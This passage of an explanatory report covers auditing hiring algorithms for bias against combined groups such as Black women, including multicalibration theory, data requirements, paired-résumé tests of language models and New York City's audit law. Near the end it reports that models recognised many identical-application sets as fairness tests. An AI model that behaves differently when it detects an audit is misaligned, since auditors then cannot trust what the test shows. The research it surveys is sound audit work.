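$$\sum_i (p^*_i - x_i)^2 - \sum_i (p^*_i - x_i - \delta)^2 = 2\delta \sum_i (p^*_i - x_i) - n\delta^2 = n\delta^2,$$

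since the gaps of the *n* people add up to *n*δ. Keeping scores between 0 and 1 can only reduce the distance further. With *N* people who all start at 0.5, the sum is at most *N*/4, and it can't fall below zero. If every correction moves at least 1% of the population by at least 5 points, each lowers the sum by at least 0.000025*N*, so there can be no more than 10,000 corrections.

In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so the algorithm estimates each gap from people whose outcomes are on record. It reuses these records, and its earlier corrections affect which people it checks next, so it could fit noise in the data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limited this risk with methods from data privacy that reveal only a little about the records at each step.

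Searching every group is slow when the family of groups is very large. "Multicalibration: Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses" proves that learning a multicalibrated score is in general as hard as weak agnostic learning. Kearns and colleagues showed that auditing for subgroup fairness is equivalent to the same problem.

### How much data the guarantee takes

Sample complexity is the number of observations needed to keep error within a chosen limit, ε, in the worst case. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* converts earlier results to a common measure of error, under which the original algorithm needed about ε⁻⁷ observations. The paper proves that about ε⁻³ are enough, and that no method can always succeed with fewer if the number of groups may grow as the auditor asks for more accuracy. Ordinary calibration needs only about ε⁻², because a score that gives everyone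 the overall success rate is calibrated, and estimating that rate to within ε takes about ε⁻² observations.

The proof that about ε⁻³ observations are necessary uses a population with about 1/ε types of people, whose success rates rise from type to type by slightly uneven amounts. The groups overlap so that a score can be multicalibrated only if it is nearly right for almost every type. Estimating one type's rate to within ε takes about ε⁻² observations, and there are about 1/ε types, which gives ε⁻³. The number of groups in this proof grows only as a power of the logarithm of 1/ε.

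Having more groups costs little. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, reached the ε⁻³ rate with a score that is a fixed function of a person's data. Earlier methods at this rate chose each score partly at random, so two identical applicants could receive different scores, which an employer might struggle to defend. For a family of |*G*| groups, the requirement is roughly

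$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^3} + \frac{\log|G|}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Ten yes-or-no characteristics can form 59,048 groups, so the logarithm is about 11. At ε = 0.01, the two terms are about 1,000,000 and 110,000.

Lu, Noarov and Roth studied a compromise, calibrated multiaccuracy, which requires calibration for the population as a whole and multiaccuracy for every group. It takes about ε⁻⁵ᐟ² observations if the scores can be partly random, and more if they must be deterministic. Predicting several linked quantities takes more data than any of these. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that predicts the average length of a patient's stay, how much it might vary and how likely it is to be exceptionally long. Predicting *k* such quantities takes about ε to the power −(*k* + 2) observations.

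| Guarantee | Observations | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | ε⁻² | 10,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, random scores | ε⁻⁵ᐟ² | 100,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed scores | ε⁻⁸ᐟ³ | 215,000 |
| Multicalibration | ε⁻³ | 1,000,000 |
| Multicalibration of three linked quantities | ε⁻⁵ | 10 billion |

These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they are useful for comparing guarantees but not for planning an audit.

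### Why a fixed legal list is easier

If the list of groups stays fixed as the auditor demands more accuracy, multicalibration needs only about ε⁻² observations, like ordinary calibration. The groups divide people into cells, each containing people who belong to exactly the same groups. A score that gives each person the average outcome of their cell is multicalibrated. There can be up to 2 to the power |*G*| cells, so the constant in front of ε⁻² can be very large.

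For groups built from protected characteristics, the constant is much smaller. Race and sex in the hiring example define eight groups (two races, two sexes and four combinations) but only four cells. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 cells rather than 2^59,048. With *k* cells and *n* observations, the typical total error is at most about √(*k*/*n*), so keeping it below ε takes about *k*/ε² observations. At ε = 0.01, that is 40,000 observations for race and sex and about 10 million for ten characteristics, compared with 1 million under the general ε⁻³ requirement. A fixed list therefore loses its advantage once there are more than about 1/ε cells.

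The cell-average score also shows how little the guarantee can mean when the list of groups is short. It would give every Black woman the same number, whatever her experience or training, so an employer who used it would be judging applicants purely by race and sex. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues warn that such a score, though perfectly calibrated for the group, harms the group's most qualified members by treating them as average. They propose calibrating scores for a much richer family of groups, including those defined by any simple combination of facts in a person's record, such as Black women with a relevant qualification. A legal list is easier to satisfy partly because it leaves out these narrower groups.

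### What size weighting costs

Suppose a regulator wants scores to be within 5 percentage points of the truth for every group that makes up at least 1% of the population. The size-weighted formula multiplies the gap by the group's share, so ε has to be 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The number of observations needed, ε⁻³, is then 8 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Checking one named group directly takes far less data. For an outcome rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of group members sampled, so the auditor needs about 400 members to estimate the group's average outcome to within 5 percentage points. If the group is 1% of the population, a random sample of 40,000 people will contain about 400 members.

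The figure of 8 billion observations is a worst case for learning a predictor. It covers any population and any large family of groups, including ones designed to be difficult, and learning from real data may take far fewer. The figure of 40,000 people is for testing whether an existing score is right on average for one group. Testing it separately at ten scores would take about 400 group members at each score, or 400,000 people in total if the members were spread evenly across the scores.

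Much of the gap between the two figures comes from using a single ε for every group. A tolerance of 0.0005 holds a 1% group to 5 points, but it holds women, who are 48% of the applicants in the hiring example, to about a tenth of a point. Nobody asked for that precision. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoided the problem for multiaccuracy by setting the same tolerance α within every group and a minimum group size γ. Their requirement is about

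$$\frac{\log|G|}{\alpha^2\,\gamma}.$$

With α at 5 points and γ at 1%, this is 40,000 times the natural logarithm of the number of groups, or about 440,000 people for 59,048 groups. For the same groups, their bound for full multicalibration is about 157 billion people. That many are enough to guarantee that their algorithm works, but nobody has shown that the task requires so many.

All these figures count people whose outcomes are on record, which rules out the applicants an employer rejected.

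### Checking a score that someone else built

A regulator usually has to check a finished score, not build a new one. In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, Okoroafor (2026) proved that for some families of groups, checking a score is computationally harder than building one.

Both tasks can use a search routine called empirical risk minimization (ERM). Here it takes a positive or negative weight for each person and returns the group whose members' weights have the highest total. For some families of groups, this search is fast even though there are too many groups to list. Okoroafor's learning algorithm builds a multicalibrated score with a manageable number of these searches, using about *d*/ε³ observations. The number *d*, called the VC dimension, measures how rich the family is. For a finite family, it is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups.

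Checking is hard because the formula uses absolute values. In the hiring example, the tool underrates Black women who score 0.3 and overrates those who score 0.7. To find this group, a search has to count underrating as positive at 0.3 and as negative at 0.7, or the two errors cancel. The regulator doesn't know the right pattern of signs in advance, and a score with *m* possible values has 2ᵐ patterns. Running an ERM search for each pattern is feasible for ten values (1,024 searches) but not for a hundred (more than 10³⁰).

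Okoroafor proved that no method avoids this problem in general, because estimating the multicalibration error, even approximately, is NP-hard for some families whose ERM search is very fast. A learner can avoid the problem because it chooses the scores and can keep their errors small as it goes, but a regulator has to measure the errors in a score that someone else produced.

The amount of data is less of an obstacle. About (*d* + *m*)/ε² observations are enough to estimate the error to within ε, and at least about √*d*/ε² are necessary. With a ten-valued score, the 59,048 groups and ε = 0.01, about 250,000 observations are enough, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

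Like the hardness of searching for groups, this hardness result does not affect a list of groups short enough to check in full. For a score with *m* values, Okoroafor also gives a quick estimate that needs fewer than 4*m* searches but can be wrong by a factor of up to √*m*, or about three when *m* is ten.

The regulator can instead measure the swap multicalibration error, a stricter quantity that uses the worst group at each score separately. Because no single sign pattern has to hold across the scores, 2*m* searches are enough, but the regulator needs about *md*/ε² observations. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so if it is low, the ordinary error is low too. If it is high, the ordinary error may still be low, but the search identifies a group at each score that anyone can then check on fresh data.

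### Whether multicalibration helps in practice

Every exact correction lowers the squared error, so in theory multicalibration does not reduce accuracy. This also suggests that the corrections may often be unnecessary. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) discusses how they improve a predictor by making it more complex, which raises the possibility that a large enough model, trained in the ordinary way, would already include their improvements.

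Hansen, Devic and colleagues ran the first large test of multicalibration algorithms in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024), applying them more than 40,000 times to over 1,000 models. They used five datasets of ordinary records, such as income and credit data, each with 10 to 20 groups, including some combinations such as Black women. They compared the original algorithm and a newer one, based on a game between two players, with isotonic regression. This standard method replaces each score with an outcome rate while keeping people in the same order. The calibration errors below are for the worst-off group on a medical survey.

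| Model | Before | Original algorithm | Game-based algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

The first three models were already fairly well calibrated, and multicalibration did not improve them significantly. It greatly improved naive Bayes, a simple method whose predicted probabilities tend to be too extreme, but isotonic regression achieved most of the same gain. The original algorithm's results are identical in every row, probably because its best settings used all the training data for corrections and left none to train the underlying model. That would also explain why the neural network's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 83.5%.

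The main practical drawback of multicalibration is that it requires holding back training data for the corrections. On mortgage records, Hansen and colleagues found that the neural network's error for its worst group was lowest when they reserved 40% of the training data for multicalibration. Overall accuracy was highest when they reserved 10%, about two points above its level at 40%. The mortgage data was also the only tabular dataset where multicalibration clearly helped neural networks. On images and text, where datasets were larger, the original multicalibration algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments, in one case from 0.07 to 0.02.

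Isotonic regression gives everyone with the same score the same correction, so an auditor shouldn't expect it to fix a problem specific to one combined group. For example, it can't help when Black women and white women who both score 0.7 have different success rates. Its good results therefore suggest that most of the group errors in these datasets came from scores that were too high or too low for everybody. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) reports a similar gain on US census data, where isotonic regression cut one model's multicalibration error from 0.047 to 0.032. Platt scaling, an older method that fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, raised it to 0.41.

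Good overall accuracy does not guarantee low bias for every group. In simulations in *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026), random forests often predicted better than a linear model on average but were more biased for particular combinations of sex and ethnicity. Removing sex and ethnicity from the inputs increased the linear model's group biases. Many employers and lenders deliberately leave these characteristics out of their models, so their scores may most need checking.

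### Use at scale

The largest known use of multicalibration is at Meta. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that runs on hundreds of the company's models and makes over a million predictions per second. The user lists the features to protect, such as age and country, but doesn't have to define groups. MCGrad trains a set of decision trees to correct the model's errors, with the model's own score as one of the inputs, so a tree can single out, say, older people with scores above 0.6. It feeds the corrected score into another round of trees and stops when predictions on held-out data no longer improve. If the first round makes those predictions worse, MCGrad keeps the model's original scores.

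Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets, starting from logistic regression. They measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any of a large collection of groups. MCGrad reduced this by 56% on average, compared with 12% for a rival tree-based method, 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original algorithm. The reduction was 93% on a census dataset of 3.2 million people but only 3% on a medical survey of about 11,000 records, which Hansen and colleagues had also used. Some of this difference comes from the measure, because even a small error produces strong evidence in a large dataset.

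When they tested only a short list of groups named in advance, MCGrad's lead nearly disappeared. It reduced the measure by 54%, compared with 51% for the rival tree-based method, which was given the groups. An auditor whose list of groups is fixed by law might therefore do about as well with a simpler method.

In live tests at Meta, 24 of 27 models did significantly better with MCGrad than with Platt scaling. On a second platform, MCGrad improved overall calibration for 86% of 120 models. It also made some models worse, and in a later round of 65 models, calibration error rose by at least 26% for the worst-affected tenth. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the failures from the first round and traced most of them to engineers' mistakes, such as drawing training and test data from different populations. These figures measure accuracy and calibration across all users, so they are good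 evidence that the method is safe to run at scale, but they don't show how much any protected group gained.

MCGrad initially had little theory behind it. A follow-up by its developers proved that its calibration error is small on average over the groups, but the error could still be large for Black women if it were small for most other groups. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, proved a guarantee that holds for every group, provided that the trees are flexible enough to correct one group within one band of scores and that a final step rounds the scores into bands. Without the rounding, the calibration error can be arbitrarily large. More flexible trees also need more observations to train reliably.

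### Why calibrated scores can still select unequally

A multicalibrated score can fail the four-fifths rule badly. Suppose the hiring tool's scores of 0.3 and 0.7 are exactly right for every group, and the employer interviews everyone who scores 0.7.

| | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.7 and get an interview | 34% | 18% |
| Score 0.3 | 66% | 82% |
| Would do well in the job | 43.6% | 37.2% |
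| Suitable applicants who get an interview | 55% | 34% |

The multicalibration error is zero, yet the selection rates are the same 34% and 18% as in the original example, with an impact ratio of 0.53. The groups' underlying suitability differs much less, with a ratio of 0.85. The cutoff magnifies this difference because a modest gap in average scores can put far fewer members of one group above the cutoff.

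Suitable Black women are also less likely than suitable Black men to get an interview. Except in special cases, such as perfect prediction, a score that is calibrated for two groups with different success rates cannot also have equal error rates for them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend calibration with an example of two cities. A forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight of them. The other city gets a 20% forecast each day, and it rains on two. The mayor of the rainy city could complain that her sunny days were given a higher chance of rain than the other city's, but nobody could have told in advance which days would be sunny.

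The argument is persuasive for weather and for their other example, a genetic disease that is more common in one population. It is weaker for hiring, because the outcome being predicted may be unfair. If job performance is measured by managers' ratings, and managers underrate Black women, a perfectly multicalibrated score will predict those ratings and pass the bias on. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address unfair data.

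A calibrated score can also exclude a group because it is based on too little information about that group. If the tool gave all 800 Black women a score of 0.372, their true average, it would be calibrated for Black women as a group, but none of them would get an interview. Checking calibration on a family of groups defined only by race and sex would miss this problem, but adding Black women with relevant training to the family would reveal it if their success rate was higher than 37.2%.

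An employer that wants more equal selection rates therefore needs another step after calibration. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) gives an efficient way to turn scores into decisions that meet a chosen fairness constraint across overlapping groups. This step may require treating people with the same score differently based on their group, which could itself be disparate treatment.

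## Testing language models with constructed applicants

An auditor who uses real applications is limited to the people who applied. If the hiring tool is a language model that reads résumés, the auditor can write the applications instead. The auditor copies one résumé, changes only the applicant's name or stated characteristics in each copy, and compares the model's decisions. Economists have used this design, called a correspondence audit, to test human employers for more than twenty years. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) points out that standard fairness software assumes data on a real population and doesn't create test cases.

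### How a paired test works

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models on 6,006 real US job postings. For each posting, they invented four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. The models gave a yes-or-no answer on whether to offer each candidate a phone interview.

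Pairs that get the same answer twice reveal no gap, so the test depends on the others. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The gap is 510 out of 24,024 pairs, or 2.1 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether luck could explain such a lopsided split:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|953-443|-1)^2}{953+443} \approx 186.$$

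Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise, because differences in qualifications cancel out. The standard error here is about 0.15 points. If the model accepted about half of all candidates, an auditor comparing two unrelated groups would need nearly nine times as many people for the same precision.

To test for discrimination against combined groups, the auditor makes four versions of each résumé, calculates the interaction effect for each résumé with the formula from the hiring example, and averages the results. The auditor can create thousands of Black women applicants, compared with only 16 in that example's small audit, and never has to infer anyone's race from a surname.

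### Names and résumés are still scarce

More queries don't produce more names. Suppose a model's acceptance rate varies by about 3 percentage points between names within the same group. With *k* names in each of four groups, the choice of names alone gives the interaction effect a standard error of

$$\frac{2 \times 3}{\sqrt{k}} \text{ percentage points}.$$

With five names per group, that is 2.7 points, no matter how many résumés use those names. With 40 names per group, as in *Bias in the Tails* (2026), it falls to about 0.9 points. The number of distinct résumés and job postings limits precision in the same way. Gao and colleagues therefore treated each posting, not each answer, as the independent unit when they calculated their margins of error.

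Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, but used only 12 base profiles for each type of decision and five name pairs for each combination of race and sex. When they left out each name and each profile in turn, no main result changed by more than 0.02 standard deviations. In a side test, the schedule happened to put Black names on weaker applications, so with one version of the instructions Black names averaged 3.01 on a five-point scale and white names 3.43. The gap nearly disappeared when they compared names on the same applications. Putting every name on every résumé prevents this error.

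### Two early experiments

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar the texts are. They added names to 554 résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and counted the closest 10% as selected. Every applicant had the surname Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a white American, so only the first name signaled race and sex.

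| Comparison | First group favored | Second group favored |
|---|---|---|
| White men and Black men | 100% of tests | 0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| White women and white men | 25.9% | 18.5% |

The remaining tests showed no significant difference. Black men did worst. A check by sex alone would have hidden this, because men's names were favored in 51.9% of those tests and women's in only 11.1%. These percentages are shares of tests with significant results and don't measure how large the gaps were.

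The result by race also depended on which white names Wilson and Caliskan used. The original white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, in line with the US population. When they used white names no more common than the Black ones, Black names did better in 51.9% of the tests and white names in 22.2%. They attribute the change to how common the names were, but the rarer white names included Wilbert and Bennie, which may also suggest an older applicant.

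An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 rate about 361,000 invented résumés for entry-level jobs on a scale of 0 to 100. They assigned qualifications at random instead of making matched copies, which in a sample this large also balances qualifications across groups on average. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.379 points higher, white women 0.223 higher and Black men 0.303 lower.

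The interaction effect is 0.379 + 0.303 − 0.223, or about 0.46 points, larger than any of the three gaps. Being Black lowered men's scores and raised women's. The two effects nearly canceled, so an auditor who checked race alone would have found that Black applicants scored only 0.074 points below white applicants, a difference barely distinguishable from chance.

The effects on hiring were small. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Compared with white men, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass, white women 1.4 points more likely and Black men 1.4 points less likely. By a rough calculation, Black men's impact ratio would be about 0.91, well above the four-fifths threshold. The researchers later tested four more models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Their summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender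 and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), reports that all five models favored women and most scored Black men below white men.

### Newer experiments

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) stated each candidate's sex, race and disability status on the résumé instead of hinting at them with a name. They made eight versions of each profile, covering every combination, and asked 29 models to choose one candidate from each pair, where the two had different qualifications. Each model made 70,800 choices across 177 occupations. The 20 models further trained to follow instructions and human norms chose women 13% more often than equally qualified men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

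These effects were close to additive on the log-odds scale. Based on the published coefficients, a Black woman's odds of being chosen were about 23% higher than those of an equally qualified white man, and a disabled Black woman's were about 14% higher. None of the three pairwise interactions was significant, and the data rule out an average interaction that changes the odds by more than about 4%. An individual model could still have a larger interaction, because the estimate pools all 20 models.

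*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) also found no interaction. Six models played job seekers of different races and sexes and rated each persona's interest in job advertisements. Interest in subtly exclusionary advertisements was lowest for Black personas, at 6.80 out of 10 for women and 6.78 for men. This is weaker evidence than the result from Wang and colleagues because there were only 120 ratings per group.

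Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, used five older models to estimate salaries. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. In all six groups, the male versions got higher average estimates than the female versions. This was true for every model, whether it played an ordinary recruiter or a senior specialist. For each model and role, the average gap was between 1% and 3%.

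Vohra and Ravikiran tested models that were current in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants. The rate for Black names was 0.2 percentage points lower than for white names (95% interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher).

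| Experiment | Models | Cue | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | First name | Closest 10% | Black men worst off |
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Name | Score out of 100 | Women favored, Black men worst off |
| Gao and colleagues | 14, from 2023 to 2026 | Name | Yes or no | Direction varies by model; no combined results |
| Wang and colleagues | 29 | Stated labels | Choice of two | Women and Black candidates favored; no significant interaction |
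| Keita and colleagues | 5 older models | Name, pronouns, wording | Salary | Men favored in all six groups |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 recent models | Name | Rating, yes or no, ranking | No significant gaps; no combined results |

Two of the experiments varied race and sex together but reported results for each separately. Their findings of no gap therefore don't rule out the pattern that An and colleagues found, in which opposite effects for Black women and Black men cancel out. Existing data could be used to check for this. By a rough calculation, the yes-or-no hiring decisions that Vohra and Ravikiran collected are enough to detect an interaction between race and sex of about one percentage point.

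### Why the results conflict

Gao and colleagues attribute the conflict to the age of the models. GPT-3.5 favored white candidates by 2.1 points and men by 1.9, while every later model either showed no significant racial gap or favored Black candidates, by up to 3.0 points. Most later models also favored women, by up to 5.8 points. Further training probably contributes to this pattern. Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after such training and found that it made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates about two and a half times as large.

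The models' age can't be the whole explanation, because the only 2023 model that Gao and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5, favored women when An and colleagues used it. One experiment asked for a yes or no about a real job posting, and the other asked for a score with little more than a job title as context. The experiments may also have used different versions of GPT-3.5.

GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, favored women for phone interviews in the test by Gao and colleagues, but estimated $899 more for men when Keita and colleagues had it play an ordinary recruiter. The male and female résumés in the second test also differed in wording; a male version might call the applicant "decisive" and a female version "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. A man's name, title and pronouns alone lowered the estimate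 by $329, which was not significant, so most of the gap in favor of men seems to have come from the wording.

For the DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral models, a man's name, title and pronouns did raise the recruiter's pay estimate, by $911 to $1,208. Yet Gao and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model favored women for interviews by 2.1 points. A model may favor women for interviews and still predict lower pay for them, perhaps because women earn less on average. An auditor should therefore test the decision that the employer uses the model to make.

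Results also depend on the context given in the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little bias when they used simple prompts with an instruction not to discriminate. When they added a company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in favor of Black and female candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran used short, plain prompts, so the models they tested might behave differently inside an employer's software.

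When a model compares candidates side by side, their order can also affect its choice. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman in 54.8% of mixed pairs, but it chose whichever candidate was in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. An auditor has to show each pair in both orders to avoid mistaking an effect of position for an effect of sex.

### What a name or label tells the model

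Vohra and Ravikiran note that names suggest social class as well as race and sex, and their design can't separate class from race. Keita and colleagues found that even changing an applicant's title from "Ms." to "Mrs." changed GPT-3.5's salary estimates by about $500. Using many names from different backgrounds helps, but if distinctively Black names suggest lower incomes on average, a larger list will have the same bias.

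The model may also fail to recognize the cue for an applicant's group. Keita and colleagues added memberships and languages to the résumés to signal race or ethnicity, then asked four models to identify each applicant's group. The models were right at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants, but only 48% of the time for Native American applicants and 8% for white ones, mostly because they answered that the group could not be determined. Comparing Black and white versions therefore largely meant comparing applicants with a recognizable background to applicants without one.

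A résumé with no name isn't a neutral baseline either. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model gave an underqualified résumé a lower score with a man's or a woman's name than with no name. An auditor who compared only Black women's résumés with nameless ones could mistake an effect of adding any name for discrimination against Black women.

Explicit labels remove doubt about what the model understood, but they may also prompt it to behave carefully. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of one application with different names, and the models ranked all four equally every time. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so the ties don't show anything specific about race. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described 89% of these sets as tests of fairness or bias. When the four applications also differed in quality,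 they did so only 2% of the time. Applications that also differ in quality make the better test, because a model that recognizes an audit may not behave as it would in actual use.

Some combinations have no natural cue. No name signals that someone is both Black and disabled, for example, and Wang and colleagues had to state disability explicitly. An auditor could signal race with a name and disability with a disability-related award, but the award is also an achievement. If one cue is subtle and the other explicit, an apparent interaction might come from that difference. Eames (2025) had a similar problem when testing human employers for *How Does the Intersection of Sex and Nonbinary Gender Identity Affect Hiring*, and used first names to signal sex and "they/them" pronouns to signal nonbinary identity. Applicants who were both nonbinary and of the minority sex in an occupation faced more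 discrimination.

Lists of American names are also of little use for testing characteristics such as caste. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes the Indian evidence as mixed. One study found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, while another swapped names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect.

### What matched résumés can't detect

A paired test measures how a cue changes a decision, and the size of that change depends on the résumés, because a small shift in score changes the decision only for applicants near the cutoff. If every test résumé is excellent, the model will accept all the copies and the measured gap will be zero, even if the employer's real applicants are mostly borderline. Sampling test résumés from the employer's past applicants would reduce this problem.

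The method also cannot detect neutral criteria that disadvantage a group. Suppose the invented hiring tool ignores names and selects 40% of applicants without a long career gap but only 10% of those with one. If 73% of the Black women and 20% of the Black men have such a gap, their selection rates are 18% and 34%, as in the original example. Changing the name on a résumé doesn't change the career gap, so both résumés in every matched pair get the same result. The audit would find no sign of disparate treatment and would miss the possible disparate impact.

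Alvarez and Ruggieri criticize such comparisons for assuming that a person's sex or race could change while everything else stayed the same. If discrimination has already affected someone's salary or work history, copying that record unchanged means treating it as neutral. Their method also adjusts the rest of the record, but the employer could dispute the causal model behind the adjustment.

An auditor can still use constructed résumés to study a neutral criterion by varying that criterion. In this example, comparing copies with and without a career gap would show that the gap lowers an applicant's chance of selection by 30 percentage points. Multiplying that by the 53-point difference between Black women and Black men in how common career gaps are gives the full 16-point difference in their selection rates. But the auditor can learn how common career gaps are in each group only from the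 records of real applicants.

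## What audit laws require for combined groups

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

### The required tables

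For a tool that selects applicants, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* requires the auditor to calculate each category's selection rate and impact ratio, using the same formulas as the four-fifths rule. The auditor does this for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of the two, which makes 23 rows in all. The categories come from a form that larger US employers file with the EEOC. Hispanic or Latino is one of the seven racial or ethnic categories, so a Black Hispanic woman counts only as a Hispanic woman.

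The invented hiring tool has only Black and white applicants, so its audit would need eight rows. The rule lets the auditor pool this employer's records with those of other employers that use the same tool, and the last column shows what could happen in that case. In this example, four other employers have the same mix of applicants and the same selection rates, except that the tool selected 33% of their Black women applicants.

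| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Impact ratio, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 5,200 | 1,608 | 30.9% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Female | 4,800 | 1,424 | 29.7% | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| White | 8,000 | 2,480 | 31.0% | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Black | 2,000 | 552 | 27.6% | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| White male | 4,000 | 1,200 | 30.0% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| White female | 4,000 | 1,280 | 32.0% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
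| Black male | 1,200 | 408 | 34.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Black female | 800 | 144 | 18.0% | 0.53 | 0.88 |

If the auditor uses the employer's own records, the employer must publish the 0.53 ratio. This improves on the federal agencies' 1979 advice that employers need not compare combined groups. But if the auditor uses pooled records, the published ratio is 0.88, which hides the problem.

The law sets no passing score, so an employer could publish the 0.53 and keep using the tool. According to the city's guidance, the law does not require any specific action based on the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The city can fine an employer for skipping the audit or failing to notify applicants. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

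### Tools that give scores

For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor instead calculates a scoring rate, the share of people in a category who score above the median for the whole sample. Impact ratios then compare scoring rates between categories.

Employers rarely use the median score as the cutoff for interviews. Suppose the hiring tool gave scores and the employer interviewed about the top 30%. If 48% of Black women and 52% of Black men scored above the median, and every other group fell in between, the ratio for Black women would be 0.92. Yet the employer's cutoff could still select 18% of Black women and 34% of Black men. The audit company Holistic AI also warned that the measure could be misleading when scores cluster around two values, in a comment on New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the city's page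 for the rule. A better rule would require the ratio at the cutoff each employer uses.

### Who can be left out

An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the category's size, its selection or scoring rate, and the auditor's reason for excluding it. In the final rule's first worked example, which has 2,571 applicants, three of the 14 combined groups are small enough to leave out.

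| Group | Applicants | Share of data | Selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 0.7% | 7 | 0.79 |
| Native American or Alaska Native men | 24 | 0.9% | 11 | 0.88 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women | 32 | 1.2% | 15 | 0.90 |

The 0.79 ratio is the only one below 0.8 in the example, and the option lets the auditor omit it. There is a statistical case for omitting it, because even if each of the 17 women had a 50% chance of selection, the tool would select seven or fewer of them about 31% of the time.

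But a minimum number of people would make more sense than a percentage, because the precision of a group's rate depends on how many people are in the group. The rule's second example has 168 applicants, so a group of four exceeds 2%. Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate. If the fourth had also scored above the median, their rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.75. By contrast, an auditor with a million pooled records could leave out a group of 19,000.

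The option also affects combined groups more than single-characteristic groups, because splitting a category by sex roughly halves it. In the first example, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders stay in the race table, but the women among them can drop out of the combined table.

The tables omit age and disability because the law requires only the sex, race and ethnicity categories on the federal form. An employer could comply every year without learning how its tool treats disabled Black women or women over forty. In Frappied, a US appeals court revived a disparate impact claim brought by women over forty.

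### Applicants of unknown race or sex

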